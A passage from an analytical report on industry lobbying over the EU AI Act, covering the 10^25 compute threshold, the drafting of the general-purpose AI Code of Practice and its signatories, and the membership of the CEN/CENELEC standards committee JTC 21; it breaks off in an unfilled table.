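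The last trilogue opened on 6 December and took some 36 hours of talks over three days. Negotiators lowered the threshold to 10^25. A lower threshold covers more models, so the Parliament's side gained ground on this point, although Wang presents the change as a further step in the retreat from strict rules.

The threshold counts all the arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. (Wang describes it as a rate per second, which would measure the speed of the hardware.) Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens would need

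6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

just over the threshold. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish the job in about a month.

Compute is a practical way to separate the tiers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. But a smaller model with better data or training methods may be more capable than one trained with more compute. Google raised a version of this objection in October 2023, arguing that the concepts used to separate the tiers might be poor indicators of risk. The Act partly addresses it by making the threshold a presumption. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the upper tier.

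Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the threshold. Mistral and Aleph Alpha therefore had no upper-tier duties at that time, which helps to explain their satisfaction. The exemption might not last, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as training runs grow.

### Four versions of the duties

The table compares the Parliament's position, the three governments' paper, the December deal and the adopted Act.

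| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, in one tier | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Unchanged (Article 51) |
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Codes of conduct | Upper tier only: test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | Unchanged (Article 55) |
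| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts named as a method | A governance body could check model cards | No compulsory outside assessment | Unchanged, but the AI Office can evaluate models (Article 92) |
| Documentation | Extensive documents and clear instructions | Model card | Technical documents and information for firms building on the model | Unchanged (Article 53) |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data, for generative models | Not mentioned | Copyright policy and summary of training content | Unchanged (Article 53) |
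| Environment | Limit and measure environmental impact | Not mentioned | Upper tier reports on energy efficiency | Technical documents state energy consumption (Annex XI) |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Exempt from documentation duties below the threshold | Unchanged (Article 53) |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

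The negotiators dropped the Parliament's rules on the quality of training data and its references to independent experts, which Microsoft had asked governments to delete. They also dropped the duty to limit environmental impact, which Google and Meta had opposed, and kept only a duty to record energy use.

The AI Act limits the duty to assess and reduce risks to the upper tier of models, although the Parliament had wanted it for every foundation model. Corporate Europe Observatory says the outcome deleted fundamental rights checks and left most developers with "only a set of transparency rules". This is accurate for the lower tier, but the assessment of upper-tier models still covers fundamental rights. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes Articles 51 to 56 as rules for models that pose systemic risks to fundamental rights.

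The documentation duties changed little. The summary of training data now covers all content used for training, not only copyrighted works. The incident reports and the copyright policy were additions to the Parliament's text.

The Act also kept the three governments' idea of codes, but changed their role. In their paper, the governments proposed codes instead of legal duties, whereas the Act uses a code to show how providers can meet such duties. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2024), an expert welcomed this flexibility because companies could help write codes that the Commission might then declare generally valid.

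Whether industry won depends on the starting point for comparison, as it does in the scoring formulas political scientists use. Developers gained a great deal compared with the Parliament's position, but lost compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models.

### Business against business

Firms that build on other companies' models had reason to oppose the three-government paper. Under its proposal, they would still have had to meet the high-risk duties for their own products, while the model's developer would have had to give them only a model card and would at first have faced no penalty for a poor one. The Act instead requires developers to give such firms the information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limits. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had anticipated this conflict in 2022, when it advised its members not to sign a letter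 against duties on general-purpose AI.

The open-source exemption creates a similar conflict among European companies. It spares developers such as Mistral some paperwork when they release a model openly. A small firm that builds on that model can inspect its published parameters but has no legal right to the documentation that a closed developer must supply.

Companies did not always take the positions this analysis would predict. A co-founder of Personio, which sells software for managing staff, signed the June 2023 letter. Employment is a listed high-risk area, so lighter duties on model developers could leave such a firm with more compliance work. Personio may have cared more about cheap access to models, or its co-founder may have agreed with the letter's general warning about competitiveness without considering who would do that work.

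The letter also split the rights holders. The heads of the publishing groups Burda and Holtzbrinck and of the media company Schibsted signed it, although the text they were criticizing included the requirement to summarize copyrighted training data.

Model developers lost on copyright. Microsoft called the duty to disclose training data "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Mensch also opposed the disclosure, and later said the Act should not force Mistral to reveal business secrets. The negotiators kept the training data summary and added the copyright policy, which helps rights holders who have opted out of having their works used for training.

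This was a victory for authors and publishers, but it is unclear how much their lobbying contributed. The Parliament had already adopted the summary requirement, and the three governments, which fought the Parliament's safety duties, did not mention copyright in their paper. Rights holders therefore only had to defend a requirement that few governments openly opposed.

The model developers also competed with one another. Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models, while Google opposed a separate tier for them. Mensch complained in November that the planned rules would give an unfair advantage to established companies, none of which were European. A compute threshold partly addressed that complaint by putting the heaviest duties on developers of the largest models.

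### How campaigners counted the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that companies and trade associations accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023 (185 of 277) and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials (84 of 97). Of the remaining Commission meetings, 12 were with civil society and one was with researchers. For the Parliament, the group used data from MEPs' declarations that the transparency project Parltrack had collected on 12 October. It counted a meeting if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type.

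Corporate Europe Observatory's press release says the first figure covers meetings "on the AI Act", but the count includes meetings on any aspect of AI. It also reveals little about the trilogue, since 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the Parliament's vote in June. The Commission figure is more relevant because those meetings peaked in June and July, when the trilogue was starting. In March 2024 the group gave a lower Commission share for 2023, 78%, without explaining the difference. The later figure may include the last months of the year.

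Neither count includes national governments, although the hardest fight over these rules took place among them. Wang counts only three registered meetings for Mistral in the Parliament's records.

The Swedish documents fill a small part of this gap. They include a 134-page paper in which Meta copied the format of the negotiators' working document. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The fourth, where the negotiators would enter their agreement, contained "Meta's suggestion" with reasons. Much of the paper is official text that Meta reproduced, although the press release describes it as 134 pages of detailed changes. The format was effective because an official who agreed with a suggestion could copy it straight into a draft. Few charities had the resources to prepare a similar paper covering dozens of articles.

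### Why the duties shrank

The gap between the Parliament's text and the Act has three main explanations: lobbying by American companies, national industrial policy, and the need for a deal before the European elections of June 2024.

Lobbying by American companies explains some details. The references to independent experts disappeared, and the tiers broadly follow what Microsoft had proposed. But the companies lobbied MEPs hardest in March 2023, when the Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI, and the Parliament still adopted its duties for general-purpose models. The companies then lost on copyright, and Google lost on the tiers.

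Wang argues that the European start-ups had more influence than the American giants, and tests three possible reasons in the thesis. Wang finds support for one, the start-ups' privileged access to their own governments. Wang also suggests that officials trusted the start-ups more because they stood for European technological independence, but concedes that the evidence for this is indirect. Wang rejects the third, a difference in message, because both groups warned about competitiveness and both used meetings and the media.

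The Swedish documents show that Google, Microsoft and Meta were sending national governments detailed papers, which weakens Wang's conclusion that American companies lacked a channel to those governments. Wang based that conclusion on finding few public records of such lobbying, but national governments seldom publish their meetings. Wang also relies on timing, since the start-ups began to lobby in June and the text had softened by December. In those months, however, the Parliament also had to bargain with the Council, whose own position had postponed the duties. The result would probably have been softer than the Parliament's text even without the start-ups' lobbying.

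Industrial policy best explains the three governments' behaviour. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that they opposed the rules essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Officials appear to have wanted national AI companies before those companies lobbied on the Act. In April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economics ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China, and treated this dependence as a risk. Officials were already receptive, so it is hard to say how much the start-ups' lobbying changed.

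Both sides settled in December because the European Parliament election was approaching. Spain's presidency of the Council was ending, and its successor, Belgium, would have had only a few weeks before the Parliament stopped work for the campaign. This deadline put pressure on both sides to give way, so it cannot explain why the negotiators kept the copyright duties and dropped the independent experts.

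None of this pressure removed the binding duties, partly because of the Council's voting rules. Blocking a law takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half the population but needed a fourth country. The Parliament could also refuse any deal that left foundation models to self-regulation. The three governments could therefore delay and weaken the Act, but they could not force through the proposals in their paper.

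Germany's approval was still in doubt in late January 2024. KI Bundesverband (2024), whose leaders had signed the open letter, said it was surprised by the hesitation. It was still critical of parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than the Act itself, because the elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months.

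The Council's ambassadors and two parliamentary committees approved the text, and the full Parliament followed on 13 March, according to *Defining the Future*. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May. KI Bundesverband wrote in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) that its members now had a largely clear picture of the rules, and that national implementation and interpretation mattered even more as a result. A month later Aleph Alpha registered its next lobbying project with the German parliament, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024), asking for the Act to be applied with little bureaucracy and uniformly across member states.

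## September 2024 to August 2025: drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives little detail on which systemic risks providers must test for or what counts as a sufficient test. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies that detail, but providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. They published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, and in the second draft they explained why they had changed particular clauses. The trilogue on the AI Act left no comparable record, so the Code is a better test of whether lobbying changed a safety rule.

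### Who could take part, and how

The AI Office began drafting the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It had chosen the experts who led the four working groups partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and wrote rules only for models with systemic risk.

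| Participants | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | Write each draft and decide which comments to accept |
| AI Office | Appoint the chairs, organise meetings, give legal advice and assess the result |
| Model providers | Comment like everyone else, and meet the chairs in separate workshops in each round |
| Civil society, rights holders, academics, trade associations and other companies | Comment in writing and attend the working groups |
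| National governments | Meet the chairs through the AI Board, where the member states sit |
| Foreign public bodies | Observe |

The European Commission published its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024 and received 354 written responses. It put the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) online on 19 December 2024 and received 336. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March 2025. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the final text came out on 10 July.

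*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that participants in the meetings submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool and voted on each other's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute or post comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said they could only react with emojis.

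At the provider workshops, fifteen US companies, nearly half of the reported guest list, could speak to the chairs, while about 350 other organisations had no access. The European Commission wrote that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions", but participants told the investigators that they never received the minutes. When the third draft came out, the Commission announced that the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. Van der Geest said that by the time civil society got its workshop, only minor changes were possible.

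Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but developers could use the workshops to explain their objections to the drafters and answer their questions. Trade associations did not have this access because the workshops were for companies that build models. The most detailed industry demands from this period therefore come from the developers.

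### Five provisions in four versions

The table follows five safety provisions through the drafts. "Stronger" means that a provider must do more or has less discretion than in the previous version, unless the cell gives another comparison.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider must assess | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Weaker: five, with narrower wording, such as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Weaker: discrimination becomes optional | Stronger: the same four risks, plus a structured search for others |
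| Outside evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Clearer but weaker: required only under set conditions | Stronger: required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Slightly weaker: covers model evaluations, with two exceptions |
| Publication of safety documents | Safety framework and reports, with redactions | Weaker: "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" will do | Weaker: relevant information, "where necessary" | Clearer: summaries of the framework and reports, where necessary |
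| Incident reporting | "serious incidents and near-misses" | Clearer on content, weaker on near-misses, which are only "encouraged" | "without undue delay", with details in separate measures | Stronger than the second draft: deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | "appropriate whistleblowing protections" | Clearer: lists channels, deadlines and banned reprisals | Mostly weaker: a ban on retaliation and a yearly notice | Weaker: the ban becomes an example of good practice |

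The final column covers only the safety and security chapter. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs describe it as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

The second draft contained performance indicators, such as documenting procedures for 100% of the relevant commitments. The chairs dropped them all from the third draft, saying that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The number of commitments also fell from 21 to 18 between these drafts, but this is a poor measure of strictness because the chairs were also merging and simplifying clauses.

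### The list of risks

The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs treated automated research as an example of lost human oversight and limited manipulation to harmful forms.

In the confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is in Germany's lobby register, a group of model providers also urged the chairs to take discrimination off the list. They argued that it was "not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities" and depended heavily on how people used the model. Corporate Europe Observatory found the demand, in identical wording, in papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of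 risks "for potential consideration".

This is level 3 evidence, but the joint paper also mentions that the chairs had raised the question in their feedback form, so they may already have been leaning towards the change. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated, but it does not show that they persuaded anyone.

The companies also had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much weaker software can discriminate too. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, replies that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A recital carries less legal weight than the definition, but this one suggests that lawmakers did not intend to exclude these risks.

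*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also in the German register, asks for "harmful manipulation" to become optional because it is "heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions". The joint paper had used the same words about discrimination two months earlier. This time the argument failed, and manipulation stayed on the final list. It may have failed because the chairs had already tied manipulation to capabilities such as persuasion and autonomy in the second draft.

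Civil society groups thought the third draft was too weak. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they objected that the chairs had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. The last two had never been on the mandatory list, though the second draft would have committed signatories to considering them. The final Code requires providers to look for further systemic risks in a structured way and lists fundamental rights among the areas to consider. That partly meets the groups' demand, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

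### Outside evaluation

In December 2023, negotiators had dropped references to independent experts from the Act's rules for AI models, as Microsoft had wanted. The Code's chairs brought back outside evaluation. Their first draft left open who would count as an expert and how much testing would be enough.

The second draft limited the duty to obtain outside assessment to risks that the provider lacked the expertise to assess itself, or for which it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment. The chairs explained that providers considered the field of outside assessors too young and feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

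In their joint paper, the providers asked for outside assessment to be optional, and for the Code to encourage it only when both conditions applied. Changing "or" to "and" would have helped the largest developers most. If a company with a big safety team built a model with a new and dangerous capability, it would need an outside assessor under the chairs' wording because the capability is new, but the providers' wording would not even encourage it to find one because it has its own experts.

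The chairs instead made outside assessment the default in the third draft, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, criticised much of that draft but welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude". The think tank interface (2025) argued for stringent third-party assessments to protect citizens and the integrity of companies' safety processes. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that technology industry bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments.

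*Key Considerations* repeated the demand to make external assessment voluntary, citing recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal or external testing. This is a fair reading, though the chairs relied on the same recital. The objection is weaker against a voluntary code than against a law, because a provider that prefers to test in-house can decline to sign and prove its compliance separately.

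Developers tried in two successive rounds to make outside evaluation optional, but the final Code still requires it. The Code exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, and a provider that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early.

A related dispute concerned how much access outside evaluators should have to models. The joint paper called it a "red line" that outsiders might get access beyond the ordinary programming interface. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* warned that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice, in which selected assessors work under strict security and confidentiality rules. The security concern is real, because people who can inspect a model's internals could also leak them. But an evaluator with only ordinary access may be unable to tell whether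 a dangerous ability is absent or merely hidden by a filter. *Key Considerations* still objected to deeper access after the third draft, so the chairs had not simply given way.

### Publication and incident reports

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the publication requirements. The first draft required providers to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model. Under the second draft, providers could publish a model card or system card, which companies usually release anyway, instead of the report. The chairs wrote that they had changed the commitment "following provider feedback" that publishing the reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act.

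This change is the first in the Act's history to reach level 4 on the scale. The clause's drafters named who had objected, what the objection was and how they had responded. But their account is not quite accurate, because they also presented the redaction of sensitive commercial information as a new concession when the first draft had allowed it in almost the same words. The only real gain for providers was that they could publish a card instead of a report.

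Providers also got a later reporting deadline. The first draft would have required them to send each report to the AI Office before deciding to release a model. Several worried that this implied official approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to release.

The joint paper still objected that parts of the publication duty fell outside the Act's scope. In the third draft, the commitment covered only information necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final text specifies summaries of the framework and the reports, which gives outsiders a clearer idea of what to expect. But it still requires publication only where necessary and exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, so the public will see less than it would have under the first draft.

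By contrast, the second draft loosened incident reporting by making reports of near-misses voluntary, though the chairs attributed this change to an inconsistency in their first draft and said that respondents had been positive about the commitment. Under the second draft, providers were to report an incident once they had confirmed their suspicion that the model was involved. The joint paper asked that providers have to investigate only a "reasonable suspicion", and *Key Considerations* called for reporting to be limited to "confirmed serious incidents".

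Under the final Code, a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes for disruption to critical infrastructure. The first report is due within two days for such disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A provider therefore has to report before it has finished investigating, which is stricter than the second draft and the opposite of what *Key Considerations* requested. Near-misses count only as background data in a report on an actual incident.

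### Whistleblowers

The second draft had the most detailed provisions on whistleblowers. Under it, companies with more than 50 employees would set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The chairs said they had added this because various participants wanted the Code to repeat the main duties of the EU's whistleblower directive.

The third draft dropped most of the whistleblower protections. Companies would only have to promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers each year of the AI Office's mailbox, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the protections as "seemingly stripped back". The new promise was wider than the passage it replaced in that it had no minimum company size and covered any systemic risk, while the earlier passage relied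 on a directive about breaches of law. The final Code lists not retaliating as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so a company can more easily argue that it has met the commitment in other ways.

The available papers do not show that industry lobbying led to the cutting of the whistleblower passage. Neither *Key opportunities* nor *Key Considerations* mentions whistleblowers, and the joint paper moves from the commitment on incidents to the one on documentation without discussing them. Companies may have complained in the workshops, or the chairs may have cut the passage because it repeated duties that the directive already imposes, which would fit their stated aim of simplifying the Code.

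### The case for structural advantage

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code. They based this on interviews with participants and on confidential papers by companies including Microsoft, Google and Meta. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". BusinessEurope told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

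The investigation's evidence on access is convincing, because several people who attended the meetings described the same restrictions, some under their own names, and the Commission's account confirms that the separate workshops took place. Participants also had to read long drafts at short notice, which was harder for small organisations with one or two people on the subject than for large companies with whole policy teams.

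The report is less convincing on results. The participants it names came mostly from civil society and writers' organisations, and it quotes no chair or company employee about why a clause changed. The Commission and the AI Office did not reply before publication. The report describes a general shift from obligations to encouragements between the second and third drafts. That is right for discrimination and several copyright measures, but the report does not mention that the chairs strengthened outside evaluation in the same revision.

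It also dates the split between mandatory and optional risks to the second draft, but the split was already in the first, under which providers "may identify further systemic risks". The second draft was slightly stricter because signatories would "commit to considering" these risks.

The investigators found that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a promise to "make reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. A source at an AI governance non-profit told them that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

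### Pressure from lawmakers and from Washington

In late March 2025, lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were diluting the Act, and that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs, was among them. According to Fortune (2025), they were worried about lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Their view matters for the dispute over discrimination because they had negotiated the text that the chairs were interpreting. It does not settle what the Act means, though, since they were only a few of its negotiators and the Council had its own intentions.

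The US government's Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter, Euronews (2025) reported at the end of April. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission had already been giving friendly signals. At the Paris AI summit in February, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

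The last months of drafting are the hardest to assess because the chairs published no drafts between March and July. In an opinion article published on 30 June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The public drafts cannot confirm or refute this claim, but the final text limits how much such access could have achieved. Compared with the third draft, it is weaker on whistleblowers and slightly narrower on outside evaluation, but stronger on the search for additional risks. Companies may still have blocked stricter wording that was never made public.

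### The contractors

The AI Office paid a consortium of three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

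On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The groups said the Commission had not responded to the criticism they made in April (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be problematic from a democratic point of view. Insiders said that the contractors organised meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary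 could have skewed the text without anyone noticing, but the investigators do not show that this happened, and the chairs could also hear the participants directly.

### Why the providers had a special place

The Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the "main addressees of the Code". They would have to carry out its measures, and the Act lets the AI Office invite them to help draft the Code. The Act made civil society's participation optional. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", in which the AI Office included civil society but gave the providers direct access.

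Providers also knew things that the drafters needed to know. The first draft required any safety report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the company used for its internal decision. This could have stopped companies from preparing a flattering version for regulators, but respondents pointed out that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs removed the rule and asked instead for the reasoning behind each decision. An outsider might not have foreseen the problem, though a company that disliked disclosure would also have had a reason to raise it.

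This defence explains why the chairs needed to talk to providers, but not why they had to do so without others present. Companies may need privacy to discuss security weaknesses or trade secrets, but the AI Office could have protected that information and still published minutes. The defence also doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for a workshop.

The last part of the defence is that a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures and that the drafters would therefore give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

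### How refusing to sign works as leverage

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the AI Act, so it will compare the cost of following the Code with the cost of proving compliance another way. If following the Code would cost a company €10 million a year and a separate proof €14 million, the drafters could add measures costing up to €4 million a year before the company would prefer not to sign. The drafters do not know these figures, and the company has reason to suggest that the limit is close. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation.

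The threat not to sign is strongest when many large providers make it together, because the AI Office would otherwise have to examine a different method of compliance for each one. The joint paper hinted at this when it asked for changes that would allow the Code "to be broadly adopted". The threat loses force if staying out looks worse than signing. The original Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules by implementing act if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or proved inadequate, and a company that stayed out could expect closer questions from regulators. In 2025 those questions were still distant, because the Commission could not enforce the rules for AI models until a year after they took effect.

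It is uncertain how far the chairs gave way to this threat. Their explanations in the second draft mention burden, feasibility and the limits of the Act, but never the risk that companies would refuse to sign, though they were unlikely to state such a motive publicly. They kept mandatory outside evaluation despite objections in both rounds, so fear of losing signatures cannot have determined every decision.

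### Who signed

By the start of August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer had. Google signed despite its earlier doubts and said it was still concerned about the Code's effect on European AI development.

So many companies may have signed because the Code demands little beyond what they already did. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and earlier international promises. That is probably true of safety frameworks and model cards, which several signatories published before the Code existed. It is less true of outside evaluation and two-day incident reports, which the companies would have had no reason to fight if they imposed no burden. The signatures show only that each company preferred the Code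 to the alternative.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Its refusal does not prove that the text is demanding. Meta had released its main models for public download, and a developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model once other people have copies. The providers' joint paper had made this point about models no longer on sale. But Mistral signed, although it also releases downloadable models. Meta may have expected the copyright rules to burden it more, since it faced lawsuits over training on pirated books, or it may have wanted to keep opposing the EU's rules in public.

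The European Commission (2025) published the Code in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the last. It praised the aim of AI safety but called the copyright rules overreach. At least one developer of very capable models therefore found the safety duties easier to accept than the copyright and transparency duties, even though the safety chapter is by far the longest. The Act's copyright and transparency duties still apply to xAI, which has to prove by other means that it meets them.

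## 2021 to 2026: the technical standards and who writes them

The Code of Practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, much of the detail comes from harmonised standards. The Commission asks two private organisations to write them, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

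JTC 21 shares its drafts and minutes only with its members, so outsiders cannot trace a clause from one version to the next, which they could do with the Code. They know a fair amount about who sits on the committee and how it reaches decisions, but much less about what any member changed.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EU product law has relied on standards since 1985, mostly to keep people physically safe. A standard for toys, for example, might restrict certain chemicals. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

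On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. It left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The table lists the steps a standard goes through, from the request to its legal effect. They come mainly from the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

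| Step | Who acts | How a company with offices in several countries can multiply its voice |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard; CEN and CENELEC accept | No special opening |
| Drafting | Experts in working groups, whom national standards bodies appoint | Several national bodies can each appoint one of its employees |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national standards body | Its offices can send the same comment in several countries |
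| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Its employees can argue for the same position in several national committees |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request | No extra seats |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal; the Parliament and governments can still object | No extra seats |

A company can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, if it pays the membership fees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, called this "a business-oriented model" when speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory. A small German firm may send someone to DIN, the German body, while a multinational can also send people to AFNOR in France and to its counterparts elsewhere. Each of these people then attends JTC 21 under a different country's name.

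This matters most in the working groups, which draft the text by consensus. Participants hear a speaker's name and country but not always their employer. One expert with long experience of AI standards recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, adding, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." An objection is harder to set aside when it seems to come from seven countries rather than one company. Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

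At the formal vote, a company's geographical spread counts for more than its number of employees, because a mirror committee in each national body agrees on the country's position. Ten employees spread across ten countries can take part in ten national debates, rather than influencing only one country's delegation. Business makes up more than half of the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch one. Civil society groups account for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, which still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit.

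A committee can have many members but few who do the work. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed on, so the job does not give Microsoft control of a country's vote. But the job goes to people who have time to attend, and other members tend to listen to them while the committee is still deciding its position.

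The evidence for this comes from a few insiders, several of them anonymous or from organisations that criticise the companies. They describe the same practices, and the membership rules make those practices possible. Nobody has shown how often the practices changed a standard.

The extra seats no longer help once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, because the Commission alone decides whether to cite it. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation. The Commission had previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, because Ernst & Young works for technology companies and has several people in JTC 21.

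### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It also added people whom others described as members and checked some other online sources, such as speakers' biographies. It found 143 people.

| Group | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
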